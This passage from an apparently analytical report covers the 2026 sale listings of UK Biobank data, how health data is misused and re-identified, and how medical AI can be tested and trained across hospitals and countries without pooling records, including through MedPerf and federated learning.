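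Language models can also do the second step of re-identification, finding the person's name. Lermen and colleagues showed in 2026 that AI agents with internet access can identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts, which would take a human investigator hours. The study did not use health records, but it matters here because the Vanderbilt analysis's reassuring conclusion depended partly on attackers having limited time and money. If a search that once took a day costs a few dollars, someone could try it on every patient in a dataset.

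UK Biobank's oversight committee says research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and wants a new outside study that accounts for the latest AI models. It also worries that a model trained on volunteers' records might reproduce them in response to certain prompts. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses the data, wants UK Biobank to repeat the study regularly as AI improves, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. A hospital that shares X-rays to test software can avoid the problem with notes by leaving them out.

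### UK Biobank records for sale

In April 2026, sellers in China advertised UK Biobank's data online. The charity had given researchers access since 2012, and for 12 years they could download de-identified records to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract that prohibited passing the data on and required deleting it when the project ended. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports more than 22,000 users in 60 countries. From August 2024, nearly all of them had to work on UK Biobank's online platform. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers take out their own results, and UK Biobank had no system for checking those results for volunteers' records.

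On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone can download free, but three seemed to offer records of individual volunteers, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers. Ian Murray, the technology minister, told MPs that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle and measurements from biological samples (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026).

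UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba removed them. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank suspended every researcher's access to the platform. It banned the hospitals involved and wrote to about 425,000 volunteers. By 22 May, 158 volunteers had confirmed that they were leaving the study, about 1 in 2,700 of those contacted.

Because each research project gets its own set of codes for the volunteers, staff could trace the records to particular hospitals.

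| Listing | Hospital whose approved project the data was traced to | What UK Biobank learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login |
| 2 | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | No clear explanation; data obtained from the seller matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |
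| 3 | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a researcher's account |

The first reports, based on statements by UK Biobank and the minister, blamed researchers with legitimate access. The institutions had approval, but the hospitals say the sellers in two of the three cases did not. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records before exporting them, which would have let the files pass as research results.

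### What the investigation could and could not establish

The oversight committee published its findings and nine recommendations in June. It concluded that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers, inform its own board and contact volunteers. An independent risk expert noted that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all the listings, so without the email the charity might never have known about them.

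The committee believes nobody bought the data. But a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from one seller, and the lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital examined a dataset he or she had obtained from a seller. Other people could have obtained data the same way before the listings were removed. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the Chinese hospitals' accounts and had little means of checking them.

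Its members all held other posts at UK Biobank, three of them as external members or chairs of advisory committees. Its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives interviewed. *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the campaign group medConfidential, calls the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". That is a little unfair, since the report sets out the charity's mistakes in detail, but the investigation was not independent.

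On the day of the suspension, one MP asked how UK Biobank could be sure that no further copies of the data existed (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026). It could not be sure, because about 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download records before the rules changed in 2024, and some 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Even a confirmation does not prove that the records were deleted. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by Science Media Centre, says that the data has leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and that no audit can recover what is already online.

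Accidental leaks may be a bigger problem than the sales. Researchers who publish their code sometimes upload the data along with it, and UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal notices to have such files removed from the website GitHub. If each notice concerned a different project, about 2% of the more than 4,000 projects that downloaded records would have leaked data. The true share could be lower, because one project can leak twice, or higher, because some leaks may go unnoticed.

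UK Biobank's contract failed to prevent misuse, whether deliberate or careless. Nobody has reported that a volunteer was identified or harmed because of the listings, so defenders of sharing can fairly say that de-identification limited the damage. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, warns that locking the data away would delay discoveries that help patients. He is right, but that does not mean researchers have to hold their own copies.

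### A slow reopening

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform to return in early May. It initially planned to limit the size of files they could export and to check exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A size limit makes it harder to copy half a million records but does little to protect small groups, since the records of 50 people with a rare disease fit in a tiny file.

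The charity then decided to keep the platform closed until it could check what researchers took out. Its chief executive announced a phased return from September, with no downloads at first (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Staff would later check a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system would take over in early 2027. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions: outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the bodies that supply health records must approve, and each institution must have completed its training and reports and deleted old data.

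The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins wrote that an outside security firm had cleared it and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By late November the dataset was reopening in stages, and University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on what they would be able to take off the platform. By then, honest researchers had lost at least six months. Some had told UK Biobank that they might miss thesis deadlines, and it extended every project by six months.

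### Hacked hospitals

Criminals who want medical records mostly steal them from hospitals and their contractors, where the records still have names. American law requires health organisations to report breaches that affect 500 or more patients. Seastedt and colleagues analysed the reports from November 2019 to November 2021 and found that 72% of breaches involved hacking and 21% unauthorised disclosure. In 2024, hackers stole data on about 190 million people, nearly 400 times the number of volunteers in UK Biobank, from Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. De-identified records are of little use to criminals who want to take out loans using stolen names and social security numbers.

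Seastedt's team contrasts these numbers with open health data, noting that the official database has no category for it and the literature contains no series of cases. But American privacy rules don't cover de-identified data, so nobody has to report a leak of it. We would therefore expect such leaks to be missing from the database whether they were rare or common.

The risk from sharing health data abroad adds to the risk from hospital hacking, because hospitals must still keep named records on their own computers to treat patients. Hacking can also make shared records easier to re-identify, since a stolen record may supply the missing name. Still, a government that wants to protect patients from identity theft would probably achieve more by improving hospital security than by stopping research.

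### How to measure a real misuse rate

Calculating the rate of re-identification or misuse requires a count of incidents and a count of the projects or patients at risk. Data holders would have to record different types of incident separately, since a shared password, a file left on GitHub, a sale of data and a successful identification do very different amounts of harm. They would also have to look for incidents instead of waiting for someone to report them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues for oversight that continues after researchers get access, with audit logs and institutions accountable for what happens to the data.

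Random audits would be the simplest way to start measuring how often shared data is misused. UK Biobank's contract lets it check whether institutions have deleted their data, and it plans to concentrate on the riskiest institutions. That is sensible for catching violations, but it will not show how common they are. If auditors also inspected 300 randomly chosen projects and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of projects broke the rules.

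Two teams could estimate the number of leaked files on the internet by searching for them independently. Suppose one team finds 40 files, the other finds 30, and 12 files are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, which suggests that it finds about 30% of all leaked files. If so, the total would be about 100, although the teams together found only 58. The estimate will be too low if both teams search the same obvious places. Data holders could check for this by planting files of invented patients online and counting how many the teams find.

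None of this would reveal someone at home who identifies a neighbour in the data. To measure how easily that could happen, data holders would have to pay researchers to try to re-identify consenting volunteers using the newest AI models, and publish the success rate for each subgroup, because an overall average can hide a high rate in a small group. If the 2 patients identified among 15,000 in the test that El Emam and colleagues reviewed had both belonged to a group of 15 with a rare disease, the overall rate would still have been 0.013%, but the rate in that group would have been 13%.

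## Testing a model where the data is kept

Hospitals can run a fairness test on their own computers and send out only the results, which avoids spreading copies of their records. Seastedt and colleagues warn that in federated learning, where several sites train one model but each keeps its own records, bias "will be harder to detect if local investigators only see their own data". The worry applies to testing too, because nobody can see a disparity between two hospitals by looking at only one of them. The hospitals can solve this problem by adding up a few numbers from each site.

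### How federated evaluation works

Federated evaluation takes five steps:

1. The organisers and the sites agree which patients to include, what proves that someone has the disease, which subgroups to compare and what threshold to use.
2. The developer packages the model so that it runs on any hospital's computer, and the organisers send it to every site.
3. Each site runs the model on its own patients and compares the output with their true diagnoses.
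4. For every subgroup, each site counts the patients with the disease and how many of them the model flagged, then does the same for patients without the disease. Staff check the counts before sending them.
5. The organisers add up the counts and calculate the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the fairness gap.

Agreeing on definitions takes the most care. Suppose one hospital counts only tuberculosis patients with a positive sputum test, while another also counts people whom a doctor treated on suspicion. Some people on the second hospital's list never had tuberculosis, so when the software correctly finds no disease in them, it will seem to have missed a case.

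A common data format makes it easier to test a model where the data is kept, though it cannot make one country's ethnic categories match another's. OHDSI, an international research community, maintains such a format for health records, along with software that runs on any database converted to it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes how researchers used these tools to test a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. They tested it on the data it was trained on, then on an outside database, and then again after retraining it on the outside data. A large improvement after retraining suggests that the original model had learned something peculiar to its first database.

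Adding up counts gives exactly the same sensitivity as pooling the records, because both methods count the same patients. More complicated statistics can come very close. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* compares a statistical model fitted to separate databases with the same model fitted to pooled records. The confidence intervals overlapped by more than 99%, and the results for subgroups also agreed closely. The paper names two established American networks that work on distributed data, PCORnet and Sentinel. Sentinel monitors the safety of medicines for the Food and Drug Administration.

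### A gap that neither hospital can see

Suppose two hospitals test the same model on two groups of patients. The table shows how many of the disease cases the model detected.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Site B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Both sites | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

An investigator at either site would report no gap. Yet across the two sites, the model misses 28% of the cases in group 2 and only 12% in group 1. The difference of 16 points is about nine times its standard error, so it is not due to chance. Eight counts are enough to expose it: the number of diseased patients and the number detected, for each group at each site. (Comparing false positive rates takes another eight.)

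The site results also show where the gap comes from. Within each hospital, the model detects disease equally well in both groups, but it does worse at site B, where 90% of group 2 patients are treated. Site B may have an older X-ray machine, or its patients may come in at an earlier stage of the disease. Retraining the model on more group 2 patients from other hospitals would probably not help. Someone with a pooled file could easily miss the difference between sites, because de-identification often removes hospital names.

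The equal results within each site are uncertain because the smaller group at each site has only 100 patients with the disease. The margin of error on the gap between the groups is about 6 points at site A and 9 at site B. Combining the two estimates narrows it to about 5 points, so there could still be a modest gap within the hospitals.

Combined totals can mislead as well. Suppose that at site A the model detects 95 of 100 cases in group 1 and 765 of 900 in group 2, and at site B it detects 675 of 900 in group 1 and 65 of 100 in group 2. The detection rate is 10 points lower for group 2 at both sites. But the combined rate is 77% for group 1 and 83% for group 2, because most group 2 cases are at site A, where the model performs better. The organisers therefore need to report the results for each site along with the total.

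### What counts leave out

Researchers can calculate a model's overall sensitivity by adding up counts from each site, but they cannot calculate its overall AUC this way. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random sick person above a random healthy one.

| | Scores of healthy people | Scores of sick people | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 100% |
| Site B | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | 100% |
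| Both sites | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 75% |

The model ranks everyone correctly within each site, but the sick people at site A score lower than the healthy people at site B. With equal numbers at both sites, the overall AUC is the average of four comparisons, matching the sick people from each site with the healthy people from each site:

(100% + 100% + 100% + 0%) / 4 = 75%

The site AUCs give only two of these four numbers. If site B's scores had been the same as site A's, the site AUCs would still have been 100%, and so would the overall AUC.

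Sites can avoid this problem by sending counts for each band of scores, such as the number of sick and healthy people who scored between 0.10 and 0.19. The organisers can then estimate the overall AUC and try other thresholds without asking the hospitals for more data. Counts by band would be enough to repeat much of Worodria and colleagues' seven-country comparison of tuberculosis software, including its separate threshold for each population. But narrower bands contain fewer patients, which makes their privacy harder to protect.

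Counts also don't show which diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a hospital lists 100 people as having tuberculosis, but 20 of them are healthy. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% will flag 72 of the 80 real cases and 2 of the 20 healthy people. Its measured sensitivity is 74%, and a researcher abroad can't tell whether the model works badly or the diagnoses are wrong. To find out, somebody at the hospital would have to recheck the 26 people the model did not flag, 18 of whom are healthy.

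### Noise and hidden counts

Even a table of counts can reveal a person's diagnosis. If a clinic reports seven patients with HIV one month and eight the next, anyone who knows who the only new patient was can infer that this person has HIV. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the counts, usually drawn from a Laplace distribution. With the privacy parameter epsilon set to 0.5, this noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 patients.

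The next table shows how this noise affects a subgroup's measured sensitivity if a site adds it to the number of detected cases but reports the exact number of diseased patients. The last column gives the error expected from chance alone if the true sensitivity were 90%.

| Diseased patients in the subgroup | Typical error from noise | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 points | 6.7 points |
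| 200 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 0.14 points | 0.7 points |

For 2,000 patients, the noise hardly matters. With fewer than about 90, it causes more error than chance does.

The error also depends on who adds the noise. Suppose ten clinics have 20 diseased patients each. If each clinic adds its own noise, the standard deviation of the total is 2.8 × √10, or 8.9 patients, which is 4.5 percentage points of sensitivity. If the clinics trust an organiser to add up the exact counts and then add noise once, the standard deviation is 1.4 points.

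Many data holders withhold small counts instead. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, does not let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10. The rule is easy to follow, but readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. A table that lists 100 diseased patients and 96 detected ones reveals that the model missed four. To prevent this, the data holder has to hide another number, and then readers cannot calculate the model's sensitivity.

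Withholding small counts can also bias the result. Suppose many clinics each have 40 diseased patients from one minority, the model detects 90% of them on average, and a clinic may report its result only if the model missed at least five. By chance, the model will miss that many at a little over a third of the clinics. None of these clinics can report a sensitivity above 87.5%, so the model will look worse for this minority than it really is. The clinics could avoid this by sending exact counts in confidence to one organiser, who adds them up before withholding any small counts.

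### MedPerf

The largest trials of federated evaluation in medicine have used MedPerf, an open platform from the non-profit group MLCommons. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the test and supplies software that prepares the data and calculates the results. Developers submit their models in a standard package. A hospital downloads the software and models, which it can run offline, and reviews the results before deciding whether to upload them. The central server records who ran each step and the results, but it holds no patient data.

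MedPerf's biggest test was a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which it ran 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues published the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). The models did well on average, but some failed badly on particular kinds of data, which a developer could not have seen from the average alone.

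The competition shows that hospitals in many countries can take part in one test without pooling their scans. Four smaller pilots are weaker evidence because two of them used public datasets to stand in for hospitals. Those two pilots tested the software but not whether a real hospital would agree to use it. Participants complained that the instructions lacked detail, that they had too little information about the datasets and that the error messages were unhelpful. The MedPerf team has since rewritten the instructions.

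MedPerf also doesn't check for fairness automatically. If the committee wants to compare men with women, it has to include sex in the data and write the comparison into the software that calculates the results.

Small groups of hospitals may not need a platform. In *FedMann*, a feasibility study on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers coordinated everything by hand. Each site tested its own model, the other site's model and a shared model on local patients.

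### Eight eye-screening systems on one hospital server

A secure research environment allows much more than exchanging counts, because researchers inside it can look at images, recheck diagnoses and make groups comparable. One of the largest independent fairness tests took place in one at Homerton hospital in east London. The hospital screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

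*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes how the evaluation was set up. The researchers invited 25 companies that make software for detecting retinopathy, and eight took part. Some companies said they withdrew because they were not confident their software would do well on these images, so the results may overstate how well the industry's software performs.

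The researchers put a server inside the hospital, and the companies sent their software to it. The companies never received the 1.2 million test images, the human graders' verdicts or the patients' details. They did receive 6,268 older images of other patients, to check that the software gave the same output on the London server as on their own computers. Each company signed an agreement to use these images only for that check and delete them afterwards.

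The companies in this study did not need the test data itself, though they received some real images. The researchers worked inside the hospital with pseudonymised records of individual patients. Rana and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as proof that outsiders can audit software "without exposing patient-level data".

Setting up the test took 96 to 460 days from the invitation to a working installation, partly because several companies had built software for the cloud and struggled to make it run offline. The fastest system then processed all the images in 13.5 hours. The slowest would have taken 105 days, which the researchers cut to 15 by running several copies at once.

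The team wanted similar precision in each ethnic group for proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage. Only about 1% of screening visits revealed it, so they used 202,886 visits. These yielded about 700 cases each in White and South Asian patients and 397 in Black patients.

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues reported the results in 2025 in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. For the two most advanced stages, every system had an overall sensitivity above 95%, and subgroups typically differed by less than 2 percentage points. They concluded that performance was equitable. That conclusion is reasonable for advanced disease, but the study's main measure was the detection of all retinopathy that needs a specialist's attention, and some systems had sizeable gaps between subgroups on that measure. The table shows four of the eight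 systems.

| System | Sensitivity, White patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False positive rate, White patients | False positive rate, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 92.4% | 87.4% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| EyeArt 3.0 | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |

DRISTi and Retmarker missed more disease in Black patients but also raised fewer false alarms among them. A lower threshold for Black patients might therefore close much of the gap in detection, if clinics were willing to use one. The threshold does not explain OphtAI's gap, because its false positive rates were almost equal in both groups. EyeArt detected disease about equally well in both groups but raised more false alarms among Black patients.

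Differences in the stage of disease explain only a little of the 7-point gap between Black and White patients. Of the cases that needed a specialist, 78% in Black patients and 70% in White patients were of the mildest kind, which DRISTi detects least well. If DRISTi had detected each stage equally well in both groups, this difference in stage would have produced a gap of about 1 point. Hospitals could send the counts for this calculation abroad without sending any images.

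### The limits of secure research environments

A secure research environment protects patients only if someone checks what researchers take out, which UK Biobank failed to do. Researchers inside can still recognise people, especially from doctors' notes. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (Casey, Dunbar and colleagues, 2025) examined hospital discharge summaries and X-ray reports in Scotland's secure environments. A commercial tool for removing identifying details had an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 80% for dates and patient numbers, against a target of above 95%.

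Researchers also cannot rely on the notes to supply labels missing from the rest of the record. Staff in three of the Scottish environments marked up thousands of documents and found fewer than 50 mentions of ethnicity.

Researchers working in one country's data environment can't compare its patients with those in another country unless someone moves records or combines results. Letting a foreign researcher log in may count as a transfer of data, as it does under European and Chinese rules. A practical arrangement would be for local researchers to investigate errors inside each country's environment and send only counts to the international organisers.

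### Protecting the developer's model

Sending the model to the data protects patients but creates risks for the developer. A hospital that has the model's files could copy the software or pass it to a competitor. Someone might also reconstruct patient records that the developer used to train the model. In 2023 Karargyris and colleagues listed protection for models as unfinished work and left it to the developers. In the London study, companies could get a confidentiality agreement if they asked for one.

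Cryptography offers stronger protection. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) evaluates a method in which the hospital and the company run the model together on encrypted data. The hospital sees the predictions but not the model's internal numbers, and the company learns nothing about the patients. Such methods used to be far too slow, but the paper reports that recent advances had made them almost 1,000 times more efficient.

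Secure hardware is another option. *TRUCE* (2024) describes running the test inside a locked section of a computer's processor. The developer encrypts the model and the data holder encrypts the test data, both with a key that works only inside that section. The hardware decrypts them there, runs the test and releases the results. Older hardware had too little memory for large models, but newer graphics chips have enough.

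Secure hardware can also produce a signed record of which software ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that running language models on such hardware is becoming practical, and cites a Microsoft service that does so. Medical AI may also come to be tested this way. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on audits in which neither side sees the other's files, cites a 2026 article about MedPerf and Google Cloud's work on brain tumours.

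If the hardware for a cross-border test is in a foreign data centre, the hospital has to send its encrypted records abroad, and privacy law may still treat them as personal data. The simplest solution is to put the hardware in the hospital's own country.

Some companies will not hand over their model in any form and offer only an online service. MedPerf can test such products, but the hospital then has to send each patient's data to the service. Regulators and buyers could instead require a version that runs locally. All eight companies in the London study supplied one, although some took months.

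### The cost to poorly equipped hospitals

Federated evaluation moves work from one central team to every hospital. Each hospital needs a suitable computer, someone to install the software and staff to check the diagnoses. Karargyris and colleagues point out that preparing data for AI is expensive, and that a hospital may take more of the risk than the developer while getting less of the benefit. The work is hardest for clinics with paper records or film X-rays, because they would have to digitise them first.

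Where internet connections are slow, sending the model to the data is more practical than sending the data to the model. The largest software package in the London study was 90 gigabytes. At 2 megabits a second, downloading it would take about four days, whereas uploading the study's 3 terabytes of images would take about 139 days. Organisers could also post the software on a hard drive, since the test can run offline.

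If hospitals have to pay for this themselves, mostly rich ones will take part, and the test will leave out the patients that existing datasets lack. The developer or the buyer should therefore pay. A health ministry could lend clinics a computer and send a technician to each in turn. Thirty clinics, each with 23 tuberculosis patients from a subgroup, could together supply the 683 needed to detect a 5-point gap, though the technician would have to get the software working at every clinic.

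### Who checks the hospital

The organisers have to trust counts they cannot recalculate. A hospital might install the model wrongly, or want a good result because it has just bought the product. If site B left out 20 of the 30 group 1 patients whom the model missed, the model's reported sensitivity in that group would rise from 70% to 87.5%, and nothing in the new counts would look odd.

Sites should therefore register their list of patients before they receive the model. The list can stay at the site, as long as the organisers get the number of patients in each subgroup and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the list. If site B registers 100 diseased patients in group 1 and later reports on 80, it will have to explain the difference. Sites using MedPerf already register their datasets, and the platform can record summary statistics about them.

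MedPerf uploads results only if the hospital approves them. This protects patients and reassures managers, but it also lets a hospital withhold a bad result. The organisers could discourage this by publishing the names of all registered sites, including those that never reported results.

The organisers can check the installation by sending every site the same few hundred public images and comparing the outputs, much as the London researchers did with each company. This won't reveal false diagnoses or altered subgroup labels, so an outside evaluator has to visit and check some of the records. If a site has mislabelled 5% of its patients, rechecking 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

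The data commons that Rana and colleagues propose would also rely on outside evaluators. In a cross-border test, the evaluator could come from a local university that neither the hospital nor the developer pays. Patients' records would stay in the country, and the organisers would no longer have to rely on the hospital's own report of the result.

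## Training a model across countries without pooling records

When a test shows that a model misses disease in one country's patients, the developer will usually want to retrain it on records from that country. Federated learning allows this without moving the records, because each hospital sends out changes to the model instead of patients' data. This can help if the model was trained on too few patients of some kind, but Grech and Pace warn that federated analysis does not remove bias or repair poor documentation.

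### How federated averaging works

Most projects start from federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016. It repeats four steps, often for dozens of rounds:

1. A server sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a while.
3. The hospitals send back the internal numbers of their copies.
4. The server averages the copies in proportion to each hospital's number of patients.

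If hospital k has n_k of the n patients and its copy has the internal numbers w_k, the new model is:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose three hospitals have 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 patients, so the smallest gets 5% of the weight in the average. If training moves one of the model's internal numbers to 1.0 at the largest hospital, 1.2 at the middle one and 3.0 at the smallest, the average is 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.13. A quite different value evidently suits the smallest hospital's patients, but the shared value stays close to the largest hospital's.

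Pooling the records would have much the same effect, since 95% of them would still come from the two larger hospitals. Federated averaging therefore tends to reproduce the imbalance that a developer may have hoped to correct. Unlike pooling, it trains a separate copy of the model at each hospital. When the hospitals' patients differ a lot, these copies drift apart during training, and their average may not work well for any hospital's patients.

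### Giving more weight to poorly served hospitals

One remedy is q-fair federated learning, a 2019 method. It multiplies each hospital's weight by the hospital's loss raised to a power q, where loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The larger q is, the more training concentrates on hospitals where the model does badly. The table shows this calculation for the three hospitals, with invented losses.

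| Patients | Loss | Weight at q = 0 | Weight at q = 1 | Weight at q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.2 | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 15,000 | 0.3 | 15% | 19% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 5% | 13% | 28% |

At q = 0, the method is ordinary federated averaging. The server recalculates the weights in each round, so a hospital loses its extra influence as the model improves there. The same formula works for groups of patients if the hospitals report the loss for each group.

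Reweighting a model to improve it for some patients usually makes it worse for others. Suppose the smallest hospital has 100 patients with the disease and the largest has 1,600. If reweighting raises the model's sensitivity from 75% to 84% at the smallest hospital but lowers it from 90% to 88% at the largest, the model catches 9 more cases at the smallest and misses 32 more at the largest. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, and the largest hospital may prefer to stop taking part.

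A high loss can also come from bad data. If a hospital has mislabelled its patients, the model will seem to do badly there, and the method will give the wrong labels more influence.

### Federations that ran on real patients

The best-known medical federation produced a model that outlines glioblastoma, a rare and deadly brain tumour, on MRI scans. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, including hospitals in Nigeria, India and Colombia. Of these sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers, 16 had supplied public scans, and six held back their patients' data for testing.

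The team started from a model trained on 231 of the public scans. They scored it by how well its outlines overlapped with expert-approved outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. For the part of the tumour that surgeons try to remove, federated training raised the score by a third, from 0.62 to about 0.82, on patients the training sites had held back. At the six sites that took no part in training, the score rose by 27%.

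More data did not always help, as an intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients did about as well as the final model on patients from outside the training sites. The published averages don't show whether Nigerian patients gained as much as American ones. The team discovered only after training that one hospital, Site 48, had drawn some of its tumour outlines wrongly. Site 48 had just 46 patients, so its errors did little harm when hospitals were weighted by size. A method that gave more weight to hospitals with a high loss would have increased its influence.

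Federated training can help most with rare diseases. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 1,428 people with anal cancer at 14 centres in Europe and Australia. They then tested how well the models ranked 277 patients at two other centres by risk, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. For survival, the federated model scored 0.72, compared with 0.60 for a model trained on 210 patients from a single centre. For spread of the cancer to other organs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.62.

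Federated averaging can also reduce a model's performance at every site. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to detect iron deficiency from routine blood counts at Amsterdam's university hospital and England's blood donation service. The averaged model had a lower AUC at both sites than the models each site had trained alone. Amsterdam got 59% of the weight in the average because it had about 1.4 times as many training records. But it supplied only about a sixth of the iron deficiency cases, because 2.8% of its records showed the condition, compared with 19.5% of the English ones.

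The team did better with FedMAP, which lets each site keep its own version of the model while pulling the versions towards a shared one. Compared with each site training alone, the AUC rose from 94.7% to 95.9% in Amsterdam and from 85.6% to 86.7% in England. FedMAP gives more weight to versions that fit their own patients well and stay close to the shared model. This is nearly the opposite of favouring poorly served sites, so the gain probably comes from letting the sites' models differ.

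Federated training usually produces models that are slightly less accurate than those trained on pooled data, but much more accurate than those trained at a single site. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles. Where both federated and pooled models were good enough for clinical use, the median difference between them was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Decentralised models were more accurate than locally trained ones in 83% of comparisons. Most of this evidence probably comes from simulations, since another review, cited by Zhang's team, found that only 5.2% of healthcare studies of federated learning reported a real-life application.

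### Federations with poorer countries

The closest thing to a test of this approach in poor countries is a tuberculosis project with centres in eight African countries. Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, connected the centres over a private network to train a model on chest X-rays. Ghana and The Gambia had no suitable X-rays of their own, so they used a public collection assembled by researchers from Qatar, Bangladesh and Malaysia. Of the 3,380 images, 1,726 came from Nigeria and 98 from Senegal. Weighting each country by its number of images would give Nigeria 51% of the influence on the model and Senegal 3%.

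Nigeria's local model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 15% in Nigeria, but 67% and 74% in Mozambique. The federated model did better across the sites, though the paper gives its results only as a chart. Most of the other local models labelled nearly everyone sick or nearly everyone healthy, so they were easy to outperform.

The test sets were also tiny. Each centre set aside a tenth of its images for testing, about 20 X-rays in Mozambique and 10 in Senegal. Several centres supplied no information on patients' sex or age, so nobody could check whether the model was fair to women or older people. The study is decent evidence that African hospitals can train a model together, but weak evidence that doing so reduces bias.

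Connections failed often, and the software could not always resume training afterwards. Hospital IT staff had little experience with AI, and those who gained it might soon leave. *Surviving the Edge* (2026) also lists unreliable networks and sites that are often offline as major obstacles in Africa. Rich countries have milder versions of these problems. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), firewalls prevented the German and Dutch sites from connecting directly, so they passed the model back and forth through a cloud storage folder.

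Two newer projects include poorer countries but have not yet trained a model on data from patients there. BloodCounts!, the consortium behind the iron deficiency study, has installed its software at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* that live training across all five still awaits approvals. Their accuracy figures come from a simulation that used data from 35,315 English blood donors and treated each of 25 donation centres as a site.

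In that simulation, federated training with FedMAP raised the average AUC from 84.5% to 87.2%, the same as training on pooled records. The weakest centres gained most, and the difference between the best and worst regions shrank from 11.7 to 6.5 points. These results are encouraging, but all the centres belonged to one English trial and differ much less from each other than a London hospital does from one in The Gambia.

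Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran a federation between London and Bangkok, but used synthetic X-rays. The run tested the connections and the approval process, and they do not claim that it improved accuracy for Thai patients.

### FairFedMed and fairness between groups

A model can work equally well at every hospital and still fail one ethnic group, because each hospital treats a mixture of patients. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for studying this. Its eye images come from 16,681 patients at one Boston hospital, whom the researchers divided into three artificial sites. Its chest X-rays come from two existing American datasets, MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert, with 10,000 images each. Although the X-rays come from different hospitals, both parts of the benchmark are simulations run on data the researchers already held.

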